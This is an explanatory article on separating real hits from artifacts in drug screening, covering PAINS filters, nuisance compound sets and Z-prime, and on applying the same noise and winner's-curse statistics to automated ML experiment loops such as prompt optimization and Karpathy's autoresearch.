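In hindsight, Dahlin and colleagues thought that running the antibody test earlier might have been more economical. It removed 89% of the compounds it received. If the dose–response step removed, say, 55%, then by the cost rule the antibody test should have come first unless it cost more than about 1.6 times as much per compound as that step. But the compounds that reached the antibody test had already passed several other steps, so the rate among fresh hits could be different. The team recommends having an orthogonal assay ready before starting a screen of this kind.

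### Fresh samples, analogues and evidence of binding

Library samples spend years in solution, and suppliers' labels are sometimes wrong. Dahlin and Walters report that in many cases the vendor's structure did not match the spectroscopic data. They recommend checking the identity and purity of each new sample, purifying it in-house, and finally remaking the most important compounds from scratch. Most of the samples they buy are about 95% pure, so a test at 10 micromolar could include roughly 0.5 micromolar of an impurity, which is enough to affect the result if the impurity is potent. Purification can also introduce a contaminant. Martin and colleagues mention that residue from a common type of purification column caused false positives in some assays.

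An orthogonal assay can catch false signals from the original readout, but it can miss artifacts that really do disable the enzyme, such as aggregators, because they lower its activity however it is measured. In Cancer Research UK's screen against PFKFB3, a cancer target, the orthogonal assay raised no concerns about the hits. The researchers then measured each compound's IC50 at two enzyme concentrations, the same principle that exposed the aggregators described earlier, and looked for unusually steep dose–response curves. One chemical family stood out as well behaved, but only when they combined these two measures.

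Close analogues of a hit provide another kind of evidence. If a compound fits a pocket in the protein, its analogues should often show some activity too, and small changes should strengthen or weaken the effect in ways a chemist can understand. Dahlin and Walters were suspicious of one hit from a screen against the enzyme PKA because all its analogues were inactive, including some that were almost identical. Screeners can make this comparison quickly by buying analogues from a catalogue.

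Artifacts can also produce such a pattern, for instance when changes to a molecule alter how readily it reacts with the protein. Dahlin and Walters call this a structure–interference relationship. Screeners therefore have good reason to look for artifacts before spending much money on analogues.

Direct evidence of binding usually comes late because it takes more work. X-ray crystallography can show where a compound sits on the protein but not how tightly it binds, and some proteins are difficult to crystallize. In surface plasmon resonance, researchers fix the protein to a chip and measure how quickly compounds attach and come off. This method can handle far more compounds if the protein tolerates being attached. In a cruder method, researchers heat the protein and check whether the compound makes it more stable.

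The three confirmed compounds in the Rtt109 campaign reduced histone acetylation, but the assay contained five proteins, so the team still had to find out which of them the compounds acted on.

### Testing an assay with known troublemakers

Screeners can also look for an assay's weaknesses before they have any hits. *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 103 compounds known to cause misleading results. A laboratory can buy them ready to test and run them through its planned assay, much as the Chagas parasite team did with a larger set. The CONS set includes aggregators, redox cyclers, compounds that react with proteins, luciferase inhibitors, and some compounds that decay into troublesome products in solution. It also includes three metal salts, because traces of metal left over from synthesis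 can produce a false hit. For assays that use living cells, it has poisons that disrupt the cell's skeleton, DNA or energy supply.

The set is useful because real hits are rare. Hu and colleagues say that a screening library should contain at least about 250,000 diverse compounds to have a good chance of yielding a few real hits. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none. If 20 of the nuisance compounds score as hits, the assay is probably vulnerable to whatever those 20 have in common. The laboratory can then change the assay or prepare the right counter-screen in advance.

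This argument needs some care because the 103 compounds are far from a random sample. They include two drugs that inhibit many kinases, a large family of enzymes, and these drugs would be genuine hits in a screen against a kinase. The set also contains only a few examples of each type, so it can reveal a weakness but can't show how many false hits it will cause in a full library.

### Where the PAINS filters came from

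The name PAINS (pan-assay interference compounds) and the best-known list of them come from Baell and Holloway's *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)* (2010). Their institute in Melbourne had screened its library of 93,212 purchased compounds many times. They took the first-round hits from six of these screening campaigns and counted how many times each compound had been a hit.

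Most of the library looked harmless, with about 73,000 compounds scoring in none of the six campaigns and another 12,000 in only one. But 2,062 compounds scored in at least four, and 362 of those scored in all six. Baell and Holloway looked for chemical substructures that these frequent hitters shared. For each candidate substructure, they divided the number of compounds that scored in two or more campaigns by the number that scored in none. This ratio was 11% for the whole library. It was 8% for amides, which are common and generally harmless, but 41% for rhodanines. They aimed for a ratio of at least 30% and refined the definitions until they had a list of 480 substructures.

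A compound that matches one of these substructures triggers an alert. The alerts covered 8,085 compounds in the library, of which 44% had been hits in two or more campaigns, compared with 5% of the rest. The difference is large, but Baell and Holloway had built the list from the same data. A collaborator's library provided a better check. The list matched 51% of its 5,237 first-round hits, compared with 5% to 12% of compounds in most vendors' catalogues. The check still used the same detection technology, AlphaScreen, in which pairs of beads give off light when a protein interaction brings them together.

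Baell and Holloway knew that a frequent hitter could be valuable. One of their own confirmed hits had scored in four of the six campaigns, and chemists had improved its potency against its real target from about 10 micromolar to single-digit nanomolar. They chose a definition of a problematic compound that would spare compounds like this one, and they conceded that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. They attributed the high rate of interference to their screening concentrations, which were mostly 25 to 50 micromolar, compared with 10 micromolar in the Rtt109 screen.

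The filters spread quickly because they were free and easy to apply. Concern about artifacts was also growing. In *The Ecstasy and Agony of Assay Interference Compounds*, Aldrich, Bertozzi and colleagues (2017) warned that 80–100% of initial hits can be artifacts if researchers do not run the right controls. Nine American Chemical Society journals published this editorial simultaneously, according to Monash Lens' *Phantom PAINS unmasked*.

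### The case against the filters

Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha raised the main objection in *Phantom PAINS* (2017). They pointed out that the PAINS list, though advertised as applying to all assays, came from six campaigns that used one technology and one proprietary library. Of the 480 alerts, 328 (68%) were based on four or fewer compounds each, which is very little evidence for rejecting a whole chemical family.

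Capuzzi and colleagues then checked the alerts against PubChem, a public database of screening results. Of the compounds with an alert, 97% were infrequent hitters even in AlphaScreen assays, the type used to create the list. Across all PubChem assays, they found no sign that compounds with alerts were unusually active. They also found 109 of the alerts in compounds that had never been hits despite being tested in many assays, and they found alerts in 87 drugs approved in the United States. *How frequently are pan-assay interference compounds active?* (2017) examined more than 23,000 extensively tested PAINS and also found a low overall hit rate, though rates varied widely between compounds.

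These results show that an alert is a poor reason to call an untested compound bad. They are less decisive for triage, where the compound is already a hit and the chemist wants to know whether to believe the result, because a chemical family can be inactive in most assays and still supply many of the false hits in one.

In the Rtt109 screen, the filters flagged 12,887 compounds in the library. Only 3.0% of these were hits, much as Capuzzi and colleagues would expect, but that was about five times the 0.56% rate among unflagged compounds. Flagged compounds made up 6% of the library and 24% of the hits. This assay depends on sulphur chemistry, which makes it especially vulnerable to reactive compounds, so the ratio between the two hit rates could be much lower in other assays. The higher rate also doesn't prove that the flagged hits were false, because the team removed them without testing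 most of them.

The PAINS filter must also have missed many artifacts. About three-quarters of the Rtt109 hits had no PAINS alert, yet the whole campaign produced only three confirmed inhibitors. Some of these misses are expected, because the list was never meant to catch aggregators, the most common source of false hits. Treating a compound without an alert as safe is a worse mistake than being too suspicious of a compound with one.

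### The reply, and newer predictors

Baell and Willem Nissink answered the critics in *Seven Year Itch* (2017), agreeing that automatic use of the filters was "fraught with danger". They still regarded PAINS as a real problem, familiar to chemists who had wasted time trying to improve such compounds. According to *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines*, they also proposed a shorter list of the 13 most common and widely recognized types. The shorter list addresses the complaint that many of the original alerts were based on a handful of compounds.

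The shorter list still flags some approved drugs. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found PAINS substructures in 12 drugs, or 3% of those on the essential medicines list, and all 12 also match the shorter list. Hu and colleagues, including Baell, argue that such drugs are a special case because researchers found them through their effects on cells or whole organisms and worked out how they acted years later. A hit from a test on one isolated protein, they say, has no such record. The distinction is fair, but it also means that chemical structure alone could not have settled whether these molecules were useful.

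Newer tools try to predict a compound's behaviour from more than a list of substructures. *Hit Dexter 2.0*, by Stork, Chen and colleagues, presents machine-learning models that predict frequent hitters. Other models estimate which atoms in a molecule are likely to react with a protein, or whether a drug-like molecule will disrupt how cells handle fats. The online tool Aggregator Advisor compares a new compound with known aggregators. These predictors can give a chemist a more specific idea of what to test for, such as aggregation or reactivity.

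Bajorath and colleagues point out that some compounds score often because they bind properly to several proteins. Many cancer drugs work this way. A model that predicts only how often compounds score, however accurately, cannot distinguish these drugs from artifacts. *How Reliable Is In Silico ADMET Profiling?* found that two popular platforms gave identical PAINS results, but this does not show that the results are correct, since programs that search for the same substructures should agree.

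Both sides can accept that an alert is a reason to test a compound, and that the test should decide whether to keep it. Bajorath and colleagues say that any PAINS alert should lead to careful follow-up, and *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* recommends orthogonal assays partly because alerts can be wrong. Dahlin and Walters prefer to flag suspicious compounds instead of discarding them. A laboratory with limited money may still leave its flagged hits until last, but it should record that it has not tested them. *Novel inhibitors that target bacterial virulence identified via HTS against intra-macrophage survival* describes a search for compounds against the bacterium *Shigella* that ended with 44 hits, including one that the researchers kept despite a PAINS alert.

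In the Rtt109 study, Dahlin and colleagues checked their assay with garcinol, a compound that was already known to inhibit related human enzymes and that contains a PAINS substructure. They found no sign that it acted through peroxide or aggregation, and it reduced histone acetylation in both the antibody test and the radioactive test. The filter they applied to their own hits would have removed garcinol before any of these tests. How garcinol reduces acetylation is still unclear, and it may never be a good starting point for a drug.

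## Measuring the noise of an ML evaluation before the search begins

Before a laboratory screens its library, it has to show that the assay can distinguish active wells from inactive ones. Testing nuisance compounds can reveal what might produce misleading readings, but a more basic step is to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. An automated research loop needs the same measurement. Without it, nobody can tell whether an edit that raised the score by 0.002 improved the program or benefited from a lucky random seed.

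### How screeners qualify an assay

The Assay Guidance Manual recommends a three-day trial for a new assay, run without any library compounds. Some wells give the highest signal the assay can produce, some the lowest, and some a signal about halfway between. Scientists alternate the three kinds across each plate and shift the pattern from one plate to the next, which helps expose drift across a plate or outer wells that dry out faster. They also prepare fresh reagents for each trial, preferably on separate days, so that the results include day-to-day variation.

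Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced the usual summary of such a trial, called Z-prime:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σₚ + σₙ) / |μₚ − μₙ|

Here μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive control (the wells that show the full effect), and μₙ and σₙ are those of the negative control (the wells that show none). If a band extends three standard deviations from each mean towards the other, Z-prime is the fraction of the distance between the means that lies between the two bands. It would be 1 for an assay with no noise, and it falls below 0 when the bands overlap.

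Suppose untreated wells average 1,000 units of light with a standard deviation of 50, and fully inhibited wells average 200 with a standard deviation of 30. Then Z′ = 1 − 3(50 + 30)/800 = 0.70. Doubling both standard deviations would lower it to 0.40.

ICCB-Longwood, a screening facility at Harvard, treats a Z-prime of 0.5 as the minimum. The Assay Guidance Manual accepts 0.4, and so does the University of Arizona's *Assay Readiness / Zprime* for tests on cells. Arizona advises against screening if the value is below 0. These cut-offs are conventions, and ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics* reports that screens using RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, have been productive even though they often score below 0.5. An assay with a high Z-prime can still produce artifacts.

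### Controls for a training run

The natural negative control in ML is an edit that changes nothing, which means running the same program again with a new seed. The positive control is a change that earlier work has shown to help. Its effect should be about as large as the gains the agent is likely to find, because almost any evaluation can detect a huge improvement.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and versions of it with published modifications, then scored each version by its average over 12 benchmarks. Three seeds of the unmodified model scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, a standard deviation of 0.0021. Eight of the 20 entries in the comparison, counting the baseline itself, fell within two standard deviations of the baseline mean.

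The best modification was Softpick, a one-line change to how the model distributes its attention over a text. Its three seeds scored 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931, with a standard deviation of 0.0013. The means differ by 0.0090, so Z-prime is

1 − 3(0.0021 + 0.0013) / 0.0090 ≈ −0.14

A screener would reject an assay with this value. Yet every Softpick run beat every baseline run, and a standard test gives a p-value of 0.005. These results are compatible because Z-prime measures whether a single measurement is enough to classify a candidate, with a wide margin for error. Averaging several runs narrows the bands. The Assay Guidance Manual accounts for this by dividing each standard deviation by √n, where n is the number of repeats each candidate will get. With six runs per version, Z-prime in this example rises to 0.54. The true value is probably somewhat lower, since choosing Softpick as the best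 of many candidates inflates its measured gain.

*ReScraper* (2026) gives a similar result. It compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a small model with five seeds on each version. The two sets of scores did not overlap, but Z-prime works out at −0.81. A loop that judges each edit by one run would fail qualification in both cases, even though the improvements are probably real.

### Where the variation comes from

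An ML program's score can change between runs for several reasons. A researcher can estimate how much each one contributes by varying it and holding the others fixed.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Change the seed that sets the weights, then reset it to a fixed value before training starts |
| Data order and other randomness during training | Keep the initial weights and change the seed afterwards |
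| Choice of training examples | Collect several independent training sets |
| Hardware and software | Run the program again with every seed fixed |
| Evaluation | Score the same trained model again, and estimate the error from using a limited set of questions |

If the sources of noise are independent, their variances add. Removing a source that contributes a tenth of the total variance therefore lowers the overall standard deviation by only about 5%.

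In April 2026, Giles Thomas tried to separate some of these sources in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*. He had trained a small, 163-million-parameter language model and tested several changes against a single baseline run. One change, gradient clipping, which limits the size of the updates during training, had lowered the test-set loss from 3.692 to 3.678 (lower is better).

Thomas first repeated the baseline with the same seed, on another machine more than a month later. The two models were bit-for-bit identical, so hardware added no noise here. He then changed only the seed, and two new runs gave losses of 3.673 and 3.654, both better than the run with gradient clipping.

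He then varied the initial weights and the later randomness separately, and concluded that most of the noise came from the weights. Recalculated from his losses, the standard deviation is 0.0085 when only the weights change and 0.006 when only the later randomness does. His own figures are higher because he did not divide by the number of runs. With only three runs in each group, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

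He ran the unchanged program with seven combinations of seeds, and the average loss was 3.674. The original baseline had the highest loss of the seven, so every change he compared with it looked better than it should have. Gradient clipping looks slightly harmful compared with the average, but compared with the three runs that started from the same weights, it looks helpful by 0.006, or about one standard deviation. Only some of the larger gains exceed this uncertainty, such as a new learning-rate schedule that reached 3.602.

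### A result of 0 out of 14

The random seed may be a minor source of noise. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) studied an AI agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the agent failed to click a filter for remote work because it misread the filter as already on. An earlier draft reported that retraining produced the correct click in 0 of 14 cases and concluded that retraining could not fix the problem.

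Sahu and Pandey then repeated the training with five seeds and tested each model on new examples. The models clicked correctly in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases. The earlier failure came from a single run, and results varied very widely between seeds, so they withdrew their conclusion.

To find the source of this variation, they combined three independently collected training sets with eight training seeds. The choice of training set accounted for 48% of the variance on this task, and the seed for about 10%. Rescoring the same model made essentially no difference. Much of the rest was variation between runs that they could not attribute to either factor; one configuration, trained twice, scored 0.05 and then 0.86.

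The 48% is a rough estimate because it rests on three training sets. Still, a team that varied only the seed would have missed most of the noise. Taking different samples from one collection of data would not have solved this. When Sahu and Pandey tried it, the standard deviation was 0.18 and none of 24 runs scored below 10%. With independent data, the standard deviation was 0.36 and three of ten runs scored below 10%.

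*GSLM2* (2026) found a similar problem in a speech model trained in two stages. The first stage contributed about 67% to 98% of the training variance, depending on the measure, so repeating only the second stage would have made the results look far more stable than they were.

### Noise in the evaluation itself

A test set is a limited sample of possible questions. If a model answers a fraction p of N questions correctly, the standard error from this sampling is √(p(1 − p)/N). This error is about 1.3 percentage points for a model that gets 67% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

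Papers usually quote this error bar, but it leaves out the variation between training runs, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found to be roughly twice as large. A longer test reduces only the sampling error. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) notes that its 15,000 test queries gave a tight interval that did not include training noise.

The date of a test can also affect the score. *zip2zip++* (2026) tested released Llama models whose standard prompt includes the current date, and their GSM8K scores changed by 1.3 to 1.7 points in a repeat test on a later day. Screeners spread their trials over several days to catch this kind of change.

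When the evaluation measures speed, the timing adds noise too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents that rewrite programs to run faster. It rescored the same finished programs and found about 1.5 points of measurement error, while the standard deviation between independent runs of an agent was 2.5 to 4.4 points.

### Comparing runs in pairs

Some of the noise cancels if both versions share it. A researcher can train the old and new programs with the same seed, subtract one score from the other, and repeat this with several seeds. If each program's scores have standard deviation σ and the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

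2σ²(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the variance of their difference, and therefore the number of runs needed. With no correlation, pairing doesn't help. Sharing a seed does not guarantee a correlation, because an edit may change the order in which the program uses its random numbers. Thomas points out that adding parameters to the attention layers would have changed his model's other initial weights.

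*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used paired seeds to test whether training first on artificial data helps a language model with 3 billion parameters. On a test of word-for-word recall, the average error fell, but it rose in one of the three pairs. The researchers judged the effect comparable to the noise and relied on evidence from other configurations instead.

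Researchers can also pair the test questions. *SAGE* (2026) checks proposed changes to an agent's instructions by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Both versions then face equally hard tasks, but how the agent carries them out still varies randomly. The usual test for right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test, ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would.

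*zip2zip++* applies this test to two models trained separately with the same recipe, which scored 67.8% and 66.0% on GSM8K. Of the 240 questions that only one model answered correctly, the higher-scoring model got 132 and the other got 108. A split at least this uneven would happen about 14% of the time by chance. Even a significant result would have shown only that these two trained models differed, so comparing recipes requires training with each one more than once.

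### How many runs a gain needs

The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the gain relative to the noise. For two recipes with the same standard deviation σ and a true difference δ, the number of runs per recipe is approximately

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

The value of z₁ sets the chance of accepting a useless change, and z₂ sets the chance of missing a real one. For a one-sided test with a 1% false-positive rate, z₁ is 2.33. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists), z₂ is 0.84. Screening laboratories use similar calculations. *Androgen Receptor Functional Analyses by High Throughput Imaging* used the same two error rates to decide how many cells to measure in each well.

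Suppose the seed standard deviation is 0.002, about what Zhao and colleagues measured, and the true gain is also 0.002. Then

n = 2 × (2.33 + 0.84)² ≈ 20

runs per recipe. At about 16 hours for each of Zhao's runs, the 40 runs would keep an eight-accelerator machine busy for almost four weeks. With a single run of each recipe, the better one would score worse about 24% of the time.

Detecting a gain of 0.004 takes only a quarter as many runs, or about five per recipe. But the formula assumes that σ is already known. If the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, each recipe needs about seven. When the formula gives 20 runs, estimating σ adds only one or two.

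A team with a fixed budget can instead use the formula to calculate the smallest gain it could reliably detect. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) did this after running the same agents repeatedly on scientific computing programs. With 40 programs, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the smallest detectable difference in speed was 1.3-fold for one model and twofold for another whose results varied more.

An estimate of σ from very few runs can be badly wrong. With three runs and normally distributed scores, a measured standard deviation of 0.002 is compatible with a true value from about 0.001 to 0.013. The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, so the 20 in the example could be as few as five or as many as several hundred. Ten runs narrow the range to about 0.0014 to 0.0037. For the solar-panel loop described earlier, ten baseline runs would take ten hours, less than half the length of its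 24-experiment campaign.

Researchers can sometimes borrow a noise estimate from a similar experiment. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* applied an estimate from eight runs of one recipe to others with only three runs each, which assumes that all the recipes are equally noisy. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores. Sahu and Pandey's results on the hardest task seemed to fall into two groups, one near 10% and the other near 80%, so a standard deviation describes them poorly. Sahu and Pandey estimate that separating two methods 18 points apart would take about 46 runs of each at that level of noise.

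Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning results were highly sensitive to the random seed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that two sets of five runs from the same algorithm can look as if they came from different methods.

### An agent that measures gains in units of noise

Jain and Linares (2026) measured noise as part of an automated research loop in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*. Their agent adjusts a program that trains a neural network to steer one spacecraft to another by imitating an optimal-control solver. The score is the average distance from the target at the end of the manoeuvre. Ten baseline runs with different seeds gave a mean of 4.04 metres and a standard deviation of 0.26 metres. After the search, the system retrains the leading configurations with fresh seeds. It counts a configuration as an improvement only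 if its new mean is at least two of these standard deviations below the baseline mean.

After 57 experiments, the agent's best single run had an error of 0.094 metres. The configuration that Jain and Linares finally chose averaged 0.101 metres over ten fresh seeds, an improvement of 15 standard deviations. In a second task, where the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, the improvement was 5.2 standard deviations, and all ten runs met the safety constraint.

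Repeating the leading configurations changed the winner in both tasks. In the docking task, where a lower score is better, a narrow network had the best single run, at 0.33. Over ten seeds, it averaged 0.61, while a wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

The margins are large partly because the baseline is weak. In the first task, a random search over the same settings reached 0.635 metres on its best run. That is about 13 standard deviations better than the baseline, although the researchers did not repeat the run with new seeds. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the agent improved on the baseline, but weak evidence that it searched well. The rule can also reject useful gains, since a true improvement of one standard deviation would almost never pass, even with ten runs on each side.

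The noise also changed as the program improved, falling from a standard deviation of 0.26 metres for the baseline to 0.007 metres for the final configuration. During the search, the system labels any change smaller than the baseline's standard deviation as within noise. An edit that cut the error from 0.3 to 0.1 metres would get this label even if the noise had become much smaller by then. A team using this method should therefore measure the noise again after a large improvement, much as the Assay Guidance Manual requires a new validation study after a major change to an assay.

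## Retesting the winners of many automated experiments

The spacecraft-docking network with the best single run lost its lead when Jain and Linares retrained it with new random seeds. That run was the best of many, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. This effect, called the winner's curse, makes the top candidate look better than it is, even when each measurement is unbiased. An agent's best results therefore need to be measured again, for the same reason that a screening laboratory retests its hits.

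### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an agent tries 16 edits that have no effect at all, and measures each with a random error of 0.3 points (one standard deviation). Any one edit is as likely to look harmful as helpful. But all 16 will look harmful only once in 65,536 attempts, so the best of them almost always looks like an improvement. Its average apparent gain is

1.77 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53 points

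The factor 1.77, written κ₁₆, is the average value of the largest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The corresponding value is 1.03 for four draws, about 2.5 for 100 and about 3.1 for 700, so the best of 700 edits with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.94 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of edits tried and shrinks faster with better measurement, since averaging four runs of each edit would halve it.

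Real searches include some edits that work. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. In the loops they studied, a language model writes K new versions of its own instructions in each round. The loop scores all of them on the same questions as the current version, and keeps the best one if it beats the current score. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. They write the measured gain of candidate k as

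measured gain = true gain + c + ηₖ

The error c is the same for every candidate in the round, because they all face the same current version on the same questions. The error ηₖ belongs to one candidate and has standard deviation e. If the true gains have standard deviation s, the share of the variation between candidates that is real is

h = s² / (s² + e²)

When the loop uses fresh data, c averages zero, and the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

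overstatement = (1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ_K

With 16 worthless edits, s and h are both zero and the formula gives the earlier figure of 0.53 points. If the true gains also have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, h is one half. The winner then appears to lead the average candidate by 0.75 points, and half of that lead is real. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

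The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it. That decision adds more bias if most edits are harmful. For example, a single edit that lowers the true score by 0.3 points, measured with an error of 0.3, will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain will be about 0.46 points too high on average.

### How a selection set wears out

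Most automated experiment loops score every round on the same selection set. Suppose that set has 256 yes-or-no questions, and the program being edited is just a list of answers to them. Each edit flips one answer, and the loop keeps the edit if the score goes up. After one pass through the list, the program scores 100%, but nothing in it would help answer a new question.

Edits to instructions or training code are much less precise, because each one can change many answers. But each decision to keep an edit still favours versions that happen to suit the particular questions used to test them. The next round then starts from a version that scored well partly by chance, and may add further chance gains.

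Hu and Tang measured this with small Qwen models, which wrote four new versions of their instructions in each round. The models sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions to find the true gains.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. Most later rewrites were therefore harmful, and the loop accepted some of them because the selection set was small.

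The formula, adjusted for the decision to accept, predicted the average overstatement well for versions accepted in the first round, before any earlier decision had used the selection set. With 16 selection questions, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. It was less accurate for individual settings such as Banking77, where the gains were 12.9 points too high and the formula predicted 7.0.

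When a later version was accepted against an already selected one, the result was only 5.2 points too high, while the formula for fresh data gave 9.7. This is probably because the later version had to beat a score that was itself inflated by luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate the cause. Lock-in slowed the build-up of error but did not prevent it. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 questions, the selection score had risen 13.6 points more than the held-out score. The difference was 7.2 points with 64 questions and 1.7 with 256.

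### Thresholds, new seeds and new data

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. For one edit with an error of 0.3 points, a threshold of 0.49 points on the apparent gain gives a 5% false-positive rate. To keep the chance of any false positive among 16 edits below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 16, which raises the threshold to 0.82 points. For 700 edits, the threshold is 1.14 points.

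The stricter threshold of 0.82 also rejects many useful edits. An edit with a true gain of 0.6 points would pass only 23% of the time. When it did pass, its measured gain would average about 1.0, an overstatement of 0.4 points, compared with 0.18 under the looser threshold. A stricter threshold lets through fewer false gains but inflates the measured size of real ones more, so a researcher should not quote an edit's passing score.

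False-discovery control is less strict than the Bonferroni correction because it allows some false winners and limits only their expected share of the accepted results. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k results. Here q is the tolerated share of false winners. If an agent tests 700 edits with q at 10% and accepts 20 of them, the weakest must have a p-value of at most about 0.003. Bonferroni at 5% would require a p-value of at most about 0.00007.

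The procedure suits a drug screen, where the laboratory measures all the compounds before choosing any. In a research loop, by contrast, each edit depends on the results of earlier ones. Statisticians have versions for tests that arrive one at a time, but these still need valid p-values, and p-values from a reused selection set may not be valid. Controlling the number of false winners also does not correct the measured gains of the real winners.

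New measurements correct the gains, but the kind a team needs depends on what it wants to claim. If it plans to use one particular trained model, held-out data can show how good that model is, and any benefit from a lucky seed is part of the model. If it claims to have found a better training recipe, it has to train again with fresh seeds, because the next person to use the recipe can't expect the same luck.

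| Remedy | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Too many false winners | Exaggerated gains, and more missed improvements |
| False-discovery control | Too high a share of false winners | Exaggerated gains, and p-values that reuse has spoiled |
| Fresh seeds | Luck in training | Edits that happen to suit the selection set |
| Fresh held-out data | Luck with the selection set | Luck in training, if the claim is about a recipe |

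A retest is unbiased only if nobody selects on its results. If a team tests five equally good finalists on the held-out set and reports the best result, the winner's curse returns on a smaller scale, with a factor of 1.16 instead of 1.77.

### A pre-registered trial of acceptance rules

Hu and Tang then tested whether better rules would lead to better final results. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. They drew a new set of 600 held-out questions for each task and used eight new seeds for every combination of task, model and rule, for a total of 336 runs. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs had finished.

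The loops' selection scores were much too high when the selection set was small. With 16 questions, the final score of the greedy loops exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their selection score by 12.5 points on average but ended 0.6 points below the original instruction on held-out questions.

A larger set of questions improved the result on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the larger. On GSM8K, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

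Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules, and none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the winner on one half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot experiment to estimate how often rewrites help and how much they vary, and kept a version only if its expected true gain was positive.

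Requiring new versions to pass McNemar's test on 16 questions reduced the held-out gain on TREC by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. To pass, a new version must get at least five more questions right than the current one, an apparent gain of 31 points. The gain fell because this threshold rejects the early rewrites that provide most of the real progress.

Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the pilot-based rule runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so any benefit is probably small. The same kind of rule improved single decisions on fresh data, mainly by accepting fewer versions. Over a whole run on reused data, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

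Hu and Tang also tried a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions that were already good. Real gains were then harder to find, and the false ones stood out more clearly:

| Task | Selection questions | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

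These averages come from only four runs each. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing the first results, and the new results went in the same direction.

They found a similar gap in GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, about twice the true gain of 19.2. But the true gain was about as large with 16 questions as with 256, probably because scoring each prompt on fewer questions left room for about ten times as much search. Searching with a small validation set can therefore be reasonable, as long as nobody treats the final score as a measurement of the true gain.

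For that measurement, Hu and Tang suggest a small audit. They scored the original and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses in its search. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

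All of this concerns instructions for small and medium-sized models, where scoring the same version twice gives nearly the same result. A loop that edits training code also has seed noise, which should increase both e in the formula and the winner's curse.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In autoresearch, which Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent edits a 630-line script that trains a small language model. It tests each edit with a five-minute training run and keeps the edit if the model's error on validation text falls. Garry's List reproduces the text of an early progress plot, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments.

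By the formula given earlier for edits that have no effect, 83 experiments would produce about four improvements by chance. This is only a rough guide, since harmful edits would lower the number, but it suggests that most of the 15 improvements were real and a few may not have been. At least one was certainly luck, because the last kept improvement in the plot was "random seed 42 -> 137", as a commenter noticed in a Hacker News discussion started by the user simonpure.

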